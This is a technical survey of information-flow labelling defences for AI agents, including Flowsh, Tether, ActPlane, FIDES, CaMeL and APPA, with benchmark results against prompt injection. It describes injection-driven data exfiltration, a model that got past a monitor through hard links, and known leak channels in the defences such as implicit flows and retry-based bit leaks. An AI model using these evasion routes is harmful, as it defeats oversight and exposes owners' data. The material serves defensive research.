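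Flowsh checks network requests and file changes at different times because it can undo only the file changes. The proxy holds each request while Flowsh processes any outstanding file records and checks the command's label against the destination. If the policy forbids the request, the proxy returns an error and the command continues running. The agent then receives an identifier for the blocked flow and can include it in its next command to ask the user for approval. The approval applies only to that flow and that command.

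Flowsh stages file changes, as YoloFS does. The command can read its own staged changes, but no program outside the sandbox can. After the command ends, Flowsh checks every changed file against the command's final label. If any change breaks the policy, the user accepts or rejects all the changes together, since applying only some could leave the project inconsistent. For example, if a command renames a file and updates a protected settings file that refers to it, applying only the rename would leave the settings file pointing to the old name.

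Flowsh then stores the command's label in an extended attribute of each file the command created or changed. An extended attribute is a small named value that the filesystem keeps with the file's inode. A changed file also keeps the restrictions it had before. The label remains after the session ends or the machine restarts, and a command in the sandbox can't alter it. Path rules can't store this record for derived files.

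Flume, an earlier labelling system for Linux, checked labels when a process read its input. A process with an open public connection couldn't read a secret file, even if it never used the connection again. Flowsh allows the read and checks what the command does afterwards, so fewer harmless commands fail.

### The customer table in Flowsh

In the billing project, the agent has to read `customers.csv` and compare it with competitors' prices. Suppose the owner labels `customers.csv` as trusted and readable by the company and the model provider, and lists it as a file that only trusted data may change. The owner also labels the project's scripts and installed programs as trusted and public. The policy is robust declassification, as in the researchers' tests, which lets a request leave if only trusted data influenced it or if the recipient may read the data.

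| Step | Label of the command | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A script reads the table and writes `churn.csv` | Trusted; company and provider | Flowsh saves `churn.csv` with this label |
| The agent fetches a competitor's price page | The same, until the page arrives and makes it untrusted | The proxy sends the request |
| The agent fetches a second price page | Untrusted; company and provider | The proxy blocks the request, and the agent may ask for approval |
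| A script adds the prices to `churn.csv` | Untrusted; company and provider | Flowsh saves the file with the new label |
| A script writes the prices into `customers.csv` | Untrusted; company and provider | Flowsh holds the change for approval |
| In a new session, a command uploads `churn.csv` to an unknown site | Untrusted; company and provider, from the file | The proxy blocks the request |

A deny list can't handle the last step. The new session starts with an empty context, and the name `churn.csv` doesn't show that the file contains customer data, but the label is still on the file.

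Fetching the second price page is harmless but still needs approval. The owner can avoid this by having the agent fetch all the prices before it opens the table. The context is then untrusted but public, so every fetch can proceed, and the agent needs no network access for the later analysis. Robust declassification is weak against mistakes, since Flowsh would also have let the agent send customer rows to the site with the first price page.

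Flowsh helps less with `vendor/tariff/`. It labels a command's output, but the harness must decide whether that output may enter the context. Kim and colleagues assume that an attacker can't observe what passes between the harness and the model, so their policies cover outgoing requests and file changes. If a compiler error quotes a licensed line, the harness receives the text correctly labeled but must itself withhold it from the hosted model.

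### How well Flowsh worked

The researchers wrote 17 tasks based on office and software work, such as answering questions from emails or comparing a private project with published research. Eleven involve untrusted data and 14 involve confidential data. They also used the 89 command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. An agent running GPT-6.2 Sol attempted each task three times with each defence, so each defence had 51 runs on the researchers' tasks and 267 on Terminal-Bench.

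The evaluation compared Flowsh with three sandboxes and a simple form of information-flow control. The lax sandbox allows everything. The standard one follows Claude Code's settings, which block changes to critical configuration files and allow connections only to common development sites. The strict one makes the filesystem read-only and allows connections only to package repositories. The simple form of information-flow control doesn't monitor commands, so it treats all shell output as untrusted and confidential.

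The security test used 19 prompt injections placed in the untrusted data. Once an injection reached the model, the attacker controlled everything the model wrote, so the results don't depend on how well GPT-6.2 Sol resists manipulation. The "ideal approver" in the table is a simulated user who refuses every tool call that an attack influenced and approves all others.

| Defence | Tasks completed, ideal approver | Approvals per completed task | Tasks completed, no approvals | Successful attacks, no approvals |
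|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lax sandbox | 96.1% | 6.7 | 94.1% | 51 of 51 |
| Standard sandbox | 76.5% | 5.7 | 76.5% | 3 of 39 |
| Strict sandbox | 47.1% | 0 | 47.1% | 0 of 39 |
| Unmonitored labels | 60.8% | 1.8 | 35.3% | 0 of 32 |
| Flowsh | 88.2% | 1.2 | 58.8% | 0 of 40 |

With an approver, Flowsh completed nearly as many of the 17 tasks as the lax sandbox and needed less than a fifth of the approvals. On Terminal-Bench, it completed 67.8% of runs with 0.4 approvals per run, compared with 77.5% and 9.7 for the lax sandbox. The difference in approvals would be smaller in practice, because the test required approval for every shell command in the lax and standard sandboxes, even those that only read a file. A harness that lets such commands through would need fewer approvals in those sandboxes.

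Flowsh's approval requests were also better timed. In 39 of the 45 attack runs where the injection reached the model, its first request was about the attack itself. This should reduce approval fatigue, since the user hasn't already clicked through several harmless requests. But the simulated user never makes mistakes, and Kim and colleagues note that nobody has yet tested whether real users make better decisions when they can see the flow they are approving.

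Without approvals, whether Flowsh finishes a task depends almost entirely on the data. It completed all 24 runs of tasks that used only trusted data or only public data. On tasks that mixed untrusted and confidential data, it completed 21 of 27 runs with an approver, at about 2.5 approvals each, and only 6 of 27 without one. The customer analysis also mixes the two, so an agent left to do it overnight with no one to approve actions will probably get stuck unless the steps are in a favourable order.

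The attack counts alone are weak evidence that Flowsh resists attacks better than the standard sandbox. If both had the same failure rate and all 79 runs were independent, all three successful attacks would still occur in the standard sandbox about 12% of the time. The runs weren't independent, since the three successes were the same attack repeated. Flowsh could also still have a failure rate of several per cent, despite 40 runs without a successful attack.

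The better reason to prefer Flowsh is how it blocks an attack. The standard sandbox stops an upload because the attacker's server isn't on its list of permitted sites. But that list includes sites where anyone can host code, so an attacker with an account on one could receive the data there. Flowsh blocks the upload because untrusted data has influenced the command and the recipient isn't allowed to read what the command has read. This rule also covers sites and wordings that no test included, if the labels are right and the monitor detects every input.

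The guarantee is narrower for changes to files. In the tests, Flowsh let untrusted data change anything in the working directory except files on a list, such as those that can start programs automatically. If the list omits a dangerous file, Flowsh protects that file no more than the standard sandbox does.

Each shell call took 412 to 982 milliseconds with Flowsh, compared with 61 to 78 in the lax sandbox. Most of the extra time went on processing the file records and reading labels. Completed tasks took 17% to 34% longer and used 17% to 55% more tokens, partly because the agent received extra instructions about labels. Flowsh also stops every process when its command ends, so an agent can't start a test server in one command and use it in the next. This restriction caused 21 of the 86 failed Terminal-Bench runs with an approver.

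### Tether: inferring actions and proving rules

Tether also stages file changes and holds network requests, but it translates the system calls into 11 kinds of action before it checks them. If a process writes to a file and has read no others, Tether records a write. If the process has read one other file, Tether records a copy, and if it has read several, a concatenation. When a process prints something, Tether records that the agent has read every file the process read, because the printed text enters the agent's context.

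Tether separates data the agent has seen from data it has only moved. In Flowsh, a command that copies the customer table returns a result with the table's label, and the harness has to account for that label in the context. In Tether, a copy that prints nothing gives the new file the table's label but leaves the context's label unchanged, so the agent can then make unrelated requests without approval.

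The same distinction is also useful for the licensed code in `vendor/tariff/`. Tether's test policy blocks any action that brings data labelled Secret into the context. If the owner labelled the licensed code Secret, a build that prints nothing could succeed, because the compiler's output goes only into object files. Tether would probably block a build that prints an error, so the agent couldn't see what to fix.

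The test policy has 24 rules plus lists of exceptions, so nobody could rule out a leak through some combination of permitted steps just by reading it. Sistla and colleagues therefore wrote it in Lean, a programming language that can check mathematical proofs. They proved that seven properties hold for any starting labels and any sequence of permitted actions. One is that data labelled Secret never enters the context of an agent that starts without any. Another is that an agent can't gain administrator rights after it has seen sensitive or untrusted data.

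The proofs cover the 11 actions, so they hold for real commands only if Tether translates system calls correctly. To test the translation, the team generated sequences of file operations, carried out each step by a randomly chosen method, and compared Tether's decisions with the correct ones. They also had another model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, try to get past the monitor in a small test environment. It succeeded 40% of the time against an early version, which failed to account for hard links, among other gaps, and never against the third version. Proofs about the policy would have been just as valid for the early version, so the tests of the translation matter as much as the proofs.

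The main evaluation replayed recorded agent runs from two collections, MonitoringBenchHonest and LinuxArena. Tether stopped all 344 harmful runs that were in scope and wrongly stopped 74 of 1,590 harmless ones, or 4.7%. Fifty of the wrongly stopped runs involved changes to protected system files that the task hadn't requested, 17 involved reads of secret files, often by a search of the whole disk, and seven involved addresses that the task description didn't mention.

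The perfect score depends largely on which runs counted as "in scope". A run counted only if every action took place in the foreground, could be captured by Tether, and was of a kind that Tether models. This excludes runs that use background processes or databases, as well as harm that depends on meaning, such as bad code written to a file the agent may edit, which flow rules can't cover. Among the other runs that could be replayed, 28.2% in MonitoringBenchHonest and 22.1% in LinuxArena would have required something to read and judge the content. Tether can block all background processes and database access instead of tracking them, but many projects need both.

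The false-positive rate is probably optimistic as well, because the team refined the policy by running it on traces from the benchmarks and adjusting rules that blocked harmless work. A new project wouldn't have a policy already fitted to its tasks.

Claude Code's auto mode, which relies on a model's judgement, stopped 91.6% of the same harmful runs and wrongly stopped 9.7% of the harmless ones. When the researchers gave it Tether's policy as text, those figures fell to 89.2% and 3.5%. Auto mode missed attacks inside scripts, where the command line didn't show what would happen. This is good evidence for monitoring what commands do, but the comparison included only runs that Tether can represent. A model might do better than Tether on the excluded runs that depend on meaning, so the two could work well together.

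### ActPlane: labels in the kernel

Zheng and colleagues first studied what developers want to control, using agent instruction files from 64 popular code repositories. They divided the files into 2,116 statements, of which 1,361 require, forbid or set conditions on something the agent does. Only 29% of these rules can be checked by looking at a single command, file access or connection. Another 16% depend on several events, such as "run the full test suite before committing" or a rule that data from `.env` must not reach the network, and 81% of the repositories have at least one rule of this kind. The remaining rules concern the contents of files or the agent's reasoning and style.

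Language models did most of the classification, and people reviewed a sample of 100 statements. The researchers also favoured recent projects about AI agents, so the percentages may not hold for software in general. Still, the percentages suggest that many owners already want rules that no list of paths could express.

ActPlane uses eBPF to attach labels to processes, files and network addresses. A rule might label any process that reads `.env` and forbid processes with that label from connecting to outside addresses. When one process starts another, or when a process reads or writes a file, the kernel adds the source's labels to the recipient's. Each set of labels is stored as 64 bits, so combining two sets takes a single operation. Depending on the rule, ActPlane blocks a forbidden action, kills the process or only sends a warning. It can also tell the agent which rule it broke and how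 to comply.

The agent can add rules for itself and any agents it starts, but it can't weaken rules that were in place before it began. Letting it add rules is useful because most of the rules in the study depend on project details that the agent learns by reading the repository, such as which command runs the tests.

The main test used 38 rules from the study. For each rule, a model wrote two traces of permitted work and three that broke the rule, making 190 in all. One of the three broke the rule directly, one through a script, and one through a file that looked harmless. The tested agent then continued each trace for up to five steps. When a trace broke a rule, the agent was scored as correct only if it learned of the problem and began to comply.

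| System | Correct outcomes |
|---|---|
| A model that judges each tool call | 48.4% |
| Pattern matching on tool calls | 45.3% |
| Labels on tool calls, from Costa and colleagues | 48.9% |
| ActPlane without explanations | 53.7% |
| ActPlane | 75.8% |

The three systems that inspect only tool calls did about as well as ActPlane when the agent broke a rule directly, but they caught almost none of the violations hidden in other files, because the tool calls showed no sign of them. This result supports Roy's conclusion about matching the text of commands.

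ActPlane detected about three-quarters of the violations both with and without explanations, so the gap between the two versions comes from how the agent responded afterward. It went on to comply in 98% of the detected cases when it received an explanation, compared with 31% when it received only a generic error. Explanations therefore matter a great deal for getting an honest agent to follow project rules, such as running the tests. They matter less for secrecy, because a blocked upload leaks nothing even if the agent doesn't understand why it was blocked.

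The undetected quarter of violations matters more to an owner with secrets to protect. These were usually missed because a model had translated the developer's sentence into too narrow a rule. Rules that were too broad caused 17 of the 18 errors on permitted work. Detection rose to 95% after one revision, but the model had seen the missed violations, and the researchers tested the new rules on those same traces. Many of the 38 rules also concern the order of steps, so the test is weak evidence of how often labelled data would escape.

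ActPlane adds much less overhead than Flowsh. With 32 rules, it added 1.9% to the time of a recorded agent session and 6.5% to a Linux kernel build. It doesn't create a sandbox for each command or keep file changes separate from the real files, so the user has no set of changes to review at the end, and any changes a command made before ActPlane stopped it remain on the disk.

### Where the first labels come from

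All three systems can follow the customer table through a copy, an archive or a script. But the table needs a label before the agent first opens it, and the systems rely largely on path patterns to assign one.

| | Flowsh | Tether | ActPlane |
|---|---|---|---|
| How a file gets its first label | The owner assigns labels by path | Patterns in the policy match its path | Patterns in the rules match its path |
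| A file that no pattern matches | In the tests, untrusted and readable only by the user | In the tests, trusted and public | No label |
| Where the system keeps labels | With the file's inode | In the monitor's own records | In tables in the kernel |

Suppose a colleague exported the customer table last year and saved it as `old/export.csv`. The owner has forgotten the file, and the pattern for `data/customers.csv` doesn't match it. With Tether's test settings, the file starts as public, so the agent may upload it. ActPlane also allows the upload, because the file has no label for a rule to match. Both systems would then track every new copy of the file accurately but with the wrong label. The same can happen with earlier versions of the table in Git's store, where the file names don't show what the files contain.

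A deny list has this problem too, since it depends on the owner knowing where the data is. Once labels are in place, the owner no longer has to predict where the agent will put copies, but still has to find the copies made before then.

Flowsh's default is safer because it would treat the forgotten export as readable only by the user, so an agent influenced by a web page couldn't send it anywhere. But every other unlabelled file gets the same label, including harmless source code, and each command that opens one becomes untrusted and confidential. An owner who gets tired of the approvals may label the whole project as trusted and public, as the researchers did with the Terminal-Bench files. That would make the export public too.

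A cautious owner could start with the strict default and relax it one folder at a time, after checking each folder's contents. Searching the disk for a few known customer names would find plain copies, but not compressed or encrypted ones. The simplest way to label Git's store would be to give all of it the strictest label of any file the team has ever committed.

Files can also lose their labels later. Kim and colleagues note that neither the Tether paper nor the ActPlane paper describes how file labels survive a restart of the monitor. If the labels don't survive, `churn.csv` reverts to the label its path gives it, and the old-copy problem returns for every derived file. Flowsh's labels survive restarts, but only the sandbox protects them. As with SELinux, `churn.csv` may lose its label when an editor outside the sandbox replaces the file. Git doesn't store the extended attributes that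 hold the labels, so a colleague who downloads the project gets none of them.

*TaintDroid* (Enck, Gilbert and colleagues, 2014) describes an older system, first presented in 2010, that modified Android to track what apps did with private data. The system assigned its first labels by source rather than by path, when an app received the data. Everything from the location sensor got a location label, and everything from the address book got a contacts label, so nobody had to list the files that might contain them. The billing company could similarly have its customer database label each export as it wrote the file. This would cover future exports under any name, but not last year's.

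### Tracking inside the program

TaintDroid also shows that looking inside a program can reduce over-tainting. If a script reads the customer table and writes only the date to a log, Flowsh over-taints the log by giving it the table's label. It would do so even if the script wrote the log before reading the table, because it checks all file changes against the command's final label.

Android apps of that period ran in an interpreter, a program that carries out the app's instructions one at a time. Enck and colleagues changed the interpreter to store a set of labels next to each variable. When an instruction adds two variables, the result gets the labels of both. When an instruction sets a variable to a constant, the variable loses its labels. A date that doesn't depend on the location therefore has no location label, even if the app read the location a moment earlier.

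In a study of 30 popular apps, TaintDroid detected 15 sending users' locations to advertising servers. Its only false alarms came from one type of phone identifier, which the researchers left out. Android used parts of that identifier as settings when it sent other data, so the identifier's label spread to nearly everything. TaintDroid slowed a demanding calculation by 32% but added only a few hundredths of a second to everyday actions such as opening a contact. Earlier systems that tracked every processor instruction slowed programs by a factor of 2 to 20.

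TaintDroid was less precise outside the interpreter. It kept one set of labels per file, stored in the same kind of extended attribute that Flowsh uses, so it treated a whole file as private if one line was private.

Finer tracking also misses flows that coarse tracking catches. TaintDroid doesn't track implicit flows, so a malicious app could read a secret bit and write one of two unlabeled constants depending on the bit's value. Flowsh would label the output either way, because the command had opened the secret file. Enck and colleagues accepted this gap because they wanted to expose careless or intrusive apps, and they state that a truly malicious app could get around TaintDroid. The gap is more serious for a coding agent, which may run a script that an attacker wrote.

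The larger obstacle is that agents run many native programs, whose code the processor runs directly. TaintDroid couldn't track native code, so it prevented apps from loading their own. That was acceptable because fewer than 5% of the popular apps the researchers checked included such code. On a programmer's machine, the compiler, the search tools and Git are all native programs, and the agent may build more during a session. Kim and colleagues note that finer tracking would need separate support for each language. It may be most realistic to add finer tracking to one interpreter that causes many false alarms, such as Python's, and keep a single label for everything else a command does.

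## What happens to labels when the data passes through the language model?

Systems such as Flowsh can record which files a command opened, but nobody can record in the same way which parts of the context led the model to write the next command. A language model computes each new token from its whole context, so a line in the first file the agent read may have influenced its fortieth tool call. The call itself rarely shows whether it did. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes propagating labels through a model as an open problem. For now, a tracker can only treat every input as having influenced the output.

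If the context consists of the messages *m*₁ to *m*ₙ, the label of the output *o* is therefore

ℓ(*o*) = ℓ(*m*₁) ⊔ ℓ(*m*₂) ⊔ … ⊔ ℓ(*m*ₙ)

The harness adds each output to the context, so every output in a session gets a label at least as strict as the previous one's.

### One price page and the rest of the session

Suppose the owner of the billing project asks the agent in one request to find a competitor's price, correct a customer's address in `data/customers.csv`, and repair a build script. Only trusted data may influence a change to the table or the script.

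| Step | Context afterwards | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The agent reads the request, the table and the script | Trusted | Allowed |
| The agent fetches the price page | Untrusted | Allowed |
| The agent corrects the address | Untrusted | Refused |
| The agent repairs the script | Untrusted | Refused |

Even if the page contains only prices, the harness has to block both edits, because it can't determine whether the new address came from the user's request or from a hidden instruction on the page. Deleting the page from the context wouldn't help, since the page may have influenced everything the model has written after reading it. The agent could make the two edits before reading the page, but in a longer task it can rarely leave all reading of outside content until last.

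### Hiding the page from the main model

Costa and colleagues built a system called FIDES that stops the context's label from rising by keeping restricted data out of the context. When a tool returns a result, FIDES compares the label of each field with the label of the context. If the field's label is no stricter, the model receives the field. Otherwise, FIDES stores the field and its label in a variable, and the model receives only the variable's name. The model can use that name in a later tool call, and FIDES fills in the contents when it runs the call.

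In the billing project, the price page would become a variable such as `#page_0`. The agent could save `#page_0` to a file without the model reading the page, so the context would stay trusted and the agent could still correct the address. Policies can also treat the parts of a call differently. For example, a policy might require a message to have a trusted recipient but allow untrusted text in the body.

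FIDES uses a second, quarantined model, which has no tools, to read the page and extract the price. Willison proposed this division between two models in 2023 as the dual-LLM pattern. The main model writes a question, such as "What is the monthly price?", and names the variable that holds the page. The quarantined model reads the page and answers, and FIDES stores the answer in a new variable, labelled with the join of the labels on everything the quarantined model received. An injection on the page may take over the quarantined model, but it can only make that model produce a false answer.

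If the agent's next step depends on the answer, the main model has to see it. The model can ask FIDES to reveal the variable, but the context then takes on the variable's label, so the page's label still blocks later work. A policy can avoid this by making an exception for answers too short to do much harm.

### How much can a short answer carry?

The main model can restrict the quarantined model to a yes-or-no answer or to a choice from a fixed list. FIDES adds the answer's type to the answer's label. A policy can then accept a yes or no from an untrusted page where it would refuse free text.

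An answer chosen from *k* options carries at most log₂ *k* bits, so *n* answers carry at most *n* log₂ *k*. To learn the whole of a random 128-bit key, an attacker needs

*n* ≥ 128 / log₂ *k*

The attacker needs at least 128 yes-or-no answers (*k* = 2). With a list of 16 options, 32 answers may be enough. An error message counts as another option if the attacker can observe it, and adding this third outcome to yes-or-no questions reduces the minimum from 128 to 81.

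This protects a long random key well if something limits the number of answers. After ten yes-or-no answers, an attacker typically still has about 2¹¹⁸ keys to try. But the limit has to cover the whole life of the key, because an attacker who gets ten answers in every session could learn the whole key after 13 sessions. Shorter secrets have much less protection, and 14 answers are enough to find a four-digit code, which has only 10,000 possible values.

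A single bit does harm when the secret is a yes-or-no fact, such as whether a particular customer is behind on payments. It can also do harm when the answer determines what the agent does. Suppose the agent asks whether the licensor has already published the code in `vendor/tariff/`, and the policy treats the answer as trusted even though it comes from a web page. A false yes could release the whole directory. Restricting the answer prevents an attacker from writing new instructions into the context, but the attacker can still choose between the actions that depend on the answer. The exception is therefore safe only where the owner could accept the wrong choice. In an example from Costa and colleagues, the agent creates a calendar event if an email asks for a meeting, so a false yes does little harm.

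### FIDES on AgentDojo

AgentDojo is a benchmark of 97 user tasks in four simulated settings: an office workspace, travel booking, a bank and the chat service Slack. It tests security by placing injections in the data the agent reads. Costa and colleagues published these results in 2025. They tested OpenAI's GPT-4o against an attack written with knowledge of the agent's tools. The percentages are the share of tasks completed when there was no attack.

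| | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% | 152 |
| Ordinary agent with label checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% | 0 |
| FIDES without label checks | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% | 21 |
| FIDES with label checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% | 0 |

With the full join (second row), the ordinary agent could no longer complete well over half of its banking and Slack tasks once a policy checked its labels. Travel results didn't drop, because many of the travel tools may run on untrusted data as long as nothing confidential leaves.

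Hiding data in variables recovered part of the loss. With checks on, FIDES completed 50% of tasks on average, compared with 42% for the ordinary agent. But GPT-4o often confused the variables, and with checks off, FIDES averaged 61%, compared with 84% for the ordinary agent. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 handled variables better, and with checks on, it widened FIDES's lead from 8 to 16 percentage points.

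The zeros in the last column depend on how the researchers labelled the data. They marked as untrusted every field that AgentDojo uses to deliver an attack, which a real owner can't do because nobody knows in advance where attackers will write. The counts also leave out attacks that only changed some text, such as a summary, without redirecting the agent or leaking data. The check is deterministic, so if the labels are correct, no wording on a page can make FIDES allow a forbidden call. The researchers didn't include restricted answers in this evaluation, so we don't know how well that exception works in practice.

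### CaMeL: turning the request into a program

Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind presented CaMeL in 2025. It settles what the agent will do before any outside data arrives. As Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe it, a privileged model receives the user's request and writes a plan in a restricted form of Python. An interpreter runs the plan and calls the tools. Where the plan has to extract something from text, it calls a quarantined model. For the competitor's price, the plan might look like this:

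```python
page = fetch_page(competitor)
price = ask_quarantined("What is the monthly price?", page)
rows = read_table("data/customers.csv")
report = compare(rows, price)
save_file("churn.csv", report)
```

The interpreter labels each value with its sources and who may read it. CaMeL calls these labels capabilities, although in computer security that word usually means unforgeable references. Here `price` comes from the website, `rows` from the company and `report` from both. Before each tool call, a policy written as a Python function checks the arguments' labels and allows or refuses the call. An injection on the page can change `price`, but it can't add a line to the program.

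Because CaMeL tracks each value separately, it doesn't need the join over the whole context. If the plan also corrects an address that the user typed into the request, the new address doesn't depend on the price page, so the policy can allow the edit.

This works when the privileged model can foresee the steps. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) points out that designs with two models can't solve tasks whose sequence of actions is given in untrusted data. Much of programming is hard to plan for a related reason, since an agent has to read the error from a failed build before it can decide what to change. The privileged model also has to write code to parse a tool's output before it has seen any. According to *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), CaMeL therefore needs a description of what each tool returns, and researchers had to add these descriptions to AgentDojo's tools. Such a description is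 fairly easy to write for a calendar tool but harder for a shell command, which can print almost anything.

### What later work found in CaMeL

Fenton's program from the 1970s, which leaks a secret through an assignment that doesn't happen, also works against CaMeL. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) shows that CaMeL raises a variable's label only on the branch that runs. In the paper's example, a variable ends up equal to a secret fact about a customer's bank balance but still has a public label, so the policy allows an email that reveals it.

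Garby and colleagues also found a way to leak more than one bit. CaMeL's interpreter runs inside an ordinary retry loop that doesn't track labels. Whether the policy blocked an attempt may depend on a secret, so each retry can reveal another bit, and as few as 128 retries could reveal the whole 128-bit key. A benign plan is unlikely to contain code that does this, so both leaks probably matter most if an attacker can influence the plan.

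Since a plan is code, a checker can examine all its branches before anything runs, as Denning and Denning's compiler did. CaMeLoT does this with a model checker, a program that searches the states a plan can reach for one that breaks a rule. If it finds one, the privileged model receives the path to that state and revises the plan. The checker treats loops cautiously, so it also rejects some safe plans. *SPA* (2026) also checks plans in advance, and joins each step's label with the label of the conditions under which the step runs.

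The other problem is that CaMeL's policy checks halved its success rate when Garby and colleagues ran it on AgentDojo's banking tasks. Their own agent always enforces its labels. It runs on an interpreter with a computer-checked proof of noninterference, although the proof doesn't rule out leaking information through whether a program finishes. The agent completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did without the checks, and two of the 1,296 attacks on it succeeded.

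*The Devil is in the Context* (2026) compares several defences on newly generated attack cases. Without a defence, 17.5% of the attacks succeeded. With CaMeL, only 2.5% succeeded, but the agent completed just 27.5% of its tasks. With PromptArmor, 7.5% succeeded and the agent completed 90% of its tasks. All the percentages are multiples of 2.5, which suggests about 40 cases, so the security difference between CaMeL and PromptArmor may be just two attacks. The difference in completed tasks is far too large to be due to chance.

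No attack succeeded on the older cases in the same comparison, even without a defence, because the researchers used a recent model. Zero successful attacks on an old benchmark is therefore much weaker evidence that a defence works than it was in 2025.

### Leaving out what the model doesn't need

The full join assumes that everything in the context affected the output, which is often untrue. If a trusted document and an untrusted web page both give the population of New York, the model can answer from the document alone.

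*Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models* (Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to give an answer a looser label when the documents with stricter labels have little effect on it. The model first answers with the full context. The system then leaves out the documents with stricter labels and measures how much less probable the original answer becomes. If the drop is within a set tolerance, the model answers again from the smaller context. The system returns only this second answer, with the label of the smaller context.

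The second run makes the label reliable because the model can't copy text from a document it no longer has. The test of influence is an estimate, and an attacker may be able to manipulate it, but a wrong estimate makes the answer worse without making its label wrong. A small leak remains because the decision to leave out a document may depend on its contents. With only two labels, that decision reveals at most one bit per answer.

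The tests used Llama-2 models, which are now very old. On questions about pairs of news articles, the smaller model found a looser label in 57% of the cases where one was possible, and the larger model in 39%. About a fifth of the looser labels left out an article that the correct answer needed. The method is also sensitive to its tolerance setting, which an owner would have to tune.

*RTBAS* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar selection before each tool call. One version uses a second model to judge which parts of the context are relevant, and the other uses a small trained network to estimate relevance from attention scores, which measure how strongly each part of the input affects the output. RTBAS joins the labels of the relevant parts and masks everything with a stricter label than the result. The model then writes the call from what is left, and if the call would break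 the policy, RTBAS asks the user whether to allow it.

In tests with GPT-4o on 629 AgentDojo attack cases, RTBAS blocked every attack that broke its policy. Under attack, it completed nearly as many tasks as an unprotected agent. Without attacks, its completion rate was 7 to 10 percentage points lower than the unprotected agent's, and it completed only 22% to 33% of the Slack tasks, many of which involve acting on untrusted pages. The tracking missed one injection because it was in text that the researchers had labelled as trusted.

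In a separate test of 37 tasks with private data, the version of RTBAS with a judge asked for an unnecessary confirmation in three tasks and the attention version in six, compared with 11 for a system that asks before every call. Both versions failed to ask in four tasks where they should have. The masking keeps a missed confirmation from leaking the data, but the agent may fail at the task.

### Inferring influence afterwards

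*Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) presents NeuroTaint, which examines the log of a finished session. It first looks for untrusted text that reappears in a tool call, either word for word or paraphrased. If it finds none, it replaces the untrusted text with something neutral and checks whether the agent would still make the call. It also keeps its records between sessions, so it can connect a report to a document the agent stored days earlier.

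NeuroTaint found 93.5% of the flows from an untrusted source to a sensitive action in 400 scenarios that the researchers built, and 92.1% of the flows it reported were real. Its combined score on the two measures was 0.928, against 0.522 for a version of FIDES. This comparison probably understates what FIDES can do. In one scenario, a poisoned search result makes the agent upload its findings to an attacker, and Cai and colleagues count FIDES as missing the influence. But under Costa and colleagues' rules, a search result in the context makes every later call untrusted, so a policy could block the upload even if the system hadn't identified its cause.

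NeuroTaint is better suited to investigation. After an incident, the owner wants to know which page caused the bad call, and a label that covers the whole context can't be used to identify that page. But NeuroTaint runs too late to prevent anything, and it misses about one flow in 15.

*GIF* (2026) proposes measuring a passage's influence by making small changes to the model's internal representation of it and seeing how far the output probabilities move. A policy could then ignore flows below a threshold. That would reduce over-tainting, but a small flow can still do harm, since one bit may be the whole secret.

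### Reading in a disposable branch

*APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) keeps the full join but confines it to a branch, which is a disposable copy of the conversation with the same label. To read a price page, the agent starts a branch. The branch becomes untrusted when it reads the page, while the original conversation stays unchanged. The branch can return a value in a form that the agent fixed beforehand, such as a number within a range or a choice from a list, and APPA then discards the rest. A branch has to start with the original's label because otherwise it could send out secrets from the copied conversation.

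In the billing project, the agent could fetch the price in a branch and then correct the address in the original conversation. APPA checks only the form of the returned price, so a hostile page can still supply a false number. Unless the owner decides to treat the number as trusted, accepting it makes the original conversation untrusted too. Discarding a branch doesn't undo what the agent did in it, such as sending a message.

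If the policy refuses a call, APPA lists the permitted ways forward, which may include getting approval for that one call or running it in a branch. Kravchenko and colleagues tested APPA in 6,600 runs with GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.7 Flash. The runs covered 24 tasks from AgentThreatBench, which collects common attacks on agents, and 20 longer corporate workflows called Bench-Corp. No attack succeeded in the 1,320 runs that APPA protected, and the agents completed 64.2% to 91% of their tasks, depending on the model and benchmark. On Bench-Corp, Luna completed 88% with all of APPA's features, 56.5% without branches and 35% without the list of ways forward.

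The 1,320 runs repeat only 44 tasks, so they can't rule out successful attacks on other tasks. Two configurations of FIDES did much worse on Bench-Corp, but Kravchenko and colleagues acknowledge that the FIDES policies left out several rules the benchmark tests, such as exactly who may receive a message. Comparing the two FIDES configurations with each other is more useful. On AgentThreatBench, adding hidden variables and a quarantined model lowered Luna's completion rate from 55.8% to 26.7%, so hiding data can still greatly reduce task completion, even with a much newer model than GPT-4o.

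The approaches differ most in what happens when a judgement about the data is wrong:

| Approach | What somebody or something has to judge | Effect of a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Full join | Nothing beyond the first labels | |
| FIDES and APPA | Whether to trust a short answer from untrusted data | A false answer can steer the agent |
| Siddiqui and colleagues; RTBAS | Which inputs the model needs | A worse answer or an unnecessary refusal |
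| NeuroTaint; GIF | Which inputs influenced the output | A harmful flow goes unnoticed |

Only the approach in the last row relies on an estimate to provide security. The others apply fixed rules, and their guarantees hold as long as the initial labels are correct and the system tracks every flow.

### Labels in Microsoft's products

Microsoft includes FIDES as an experimental feature in the Python version of its Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents. Developers label what each tool returns. For tools that change or send something, they also set whether the tool accepts untrusted data and how confidential the data may be. The framework hides untrusted results in variables by default. A trial mode tracks labels without blocking anything, so a team can see what a policy would have stopped.

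Microsoft's main example is an agent that sorts bug reports in a public repository. An attacker files a report with a hidden instruction to read `.env` and post its contents as a comment. With hiding switched off, the model may follow the instruction. FIDES allows the read, labels the contents private and then blocks the comment. By then, a hosted model has already received the password in the file. Costa and colleagues assume that no attacker can observe what passes between the harness and the model, but note that a policy could also check requests to the model. An owner who doesn't want the model to see `.env` still needs a rule that blocks the read.

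The framework treats unlabelled tool output as untrusted but public. Microsoft describes this as secure by default, which is true for integrity but not for confidentiality, because public is the loosest confidentiality label. If a developer forgets to label the tool that reads `customers.csv`, the agent can post the rows anywhere that accepts untrusted data. Owners with private data should change the default.

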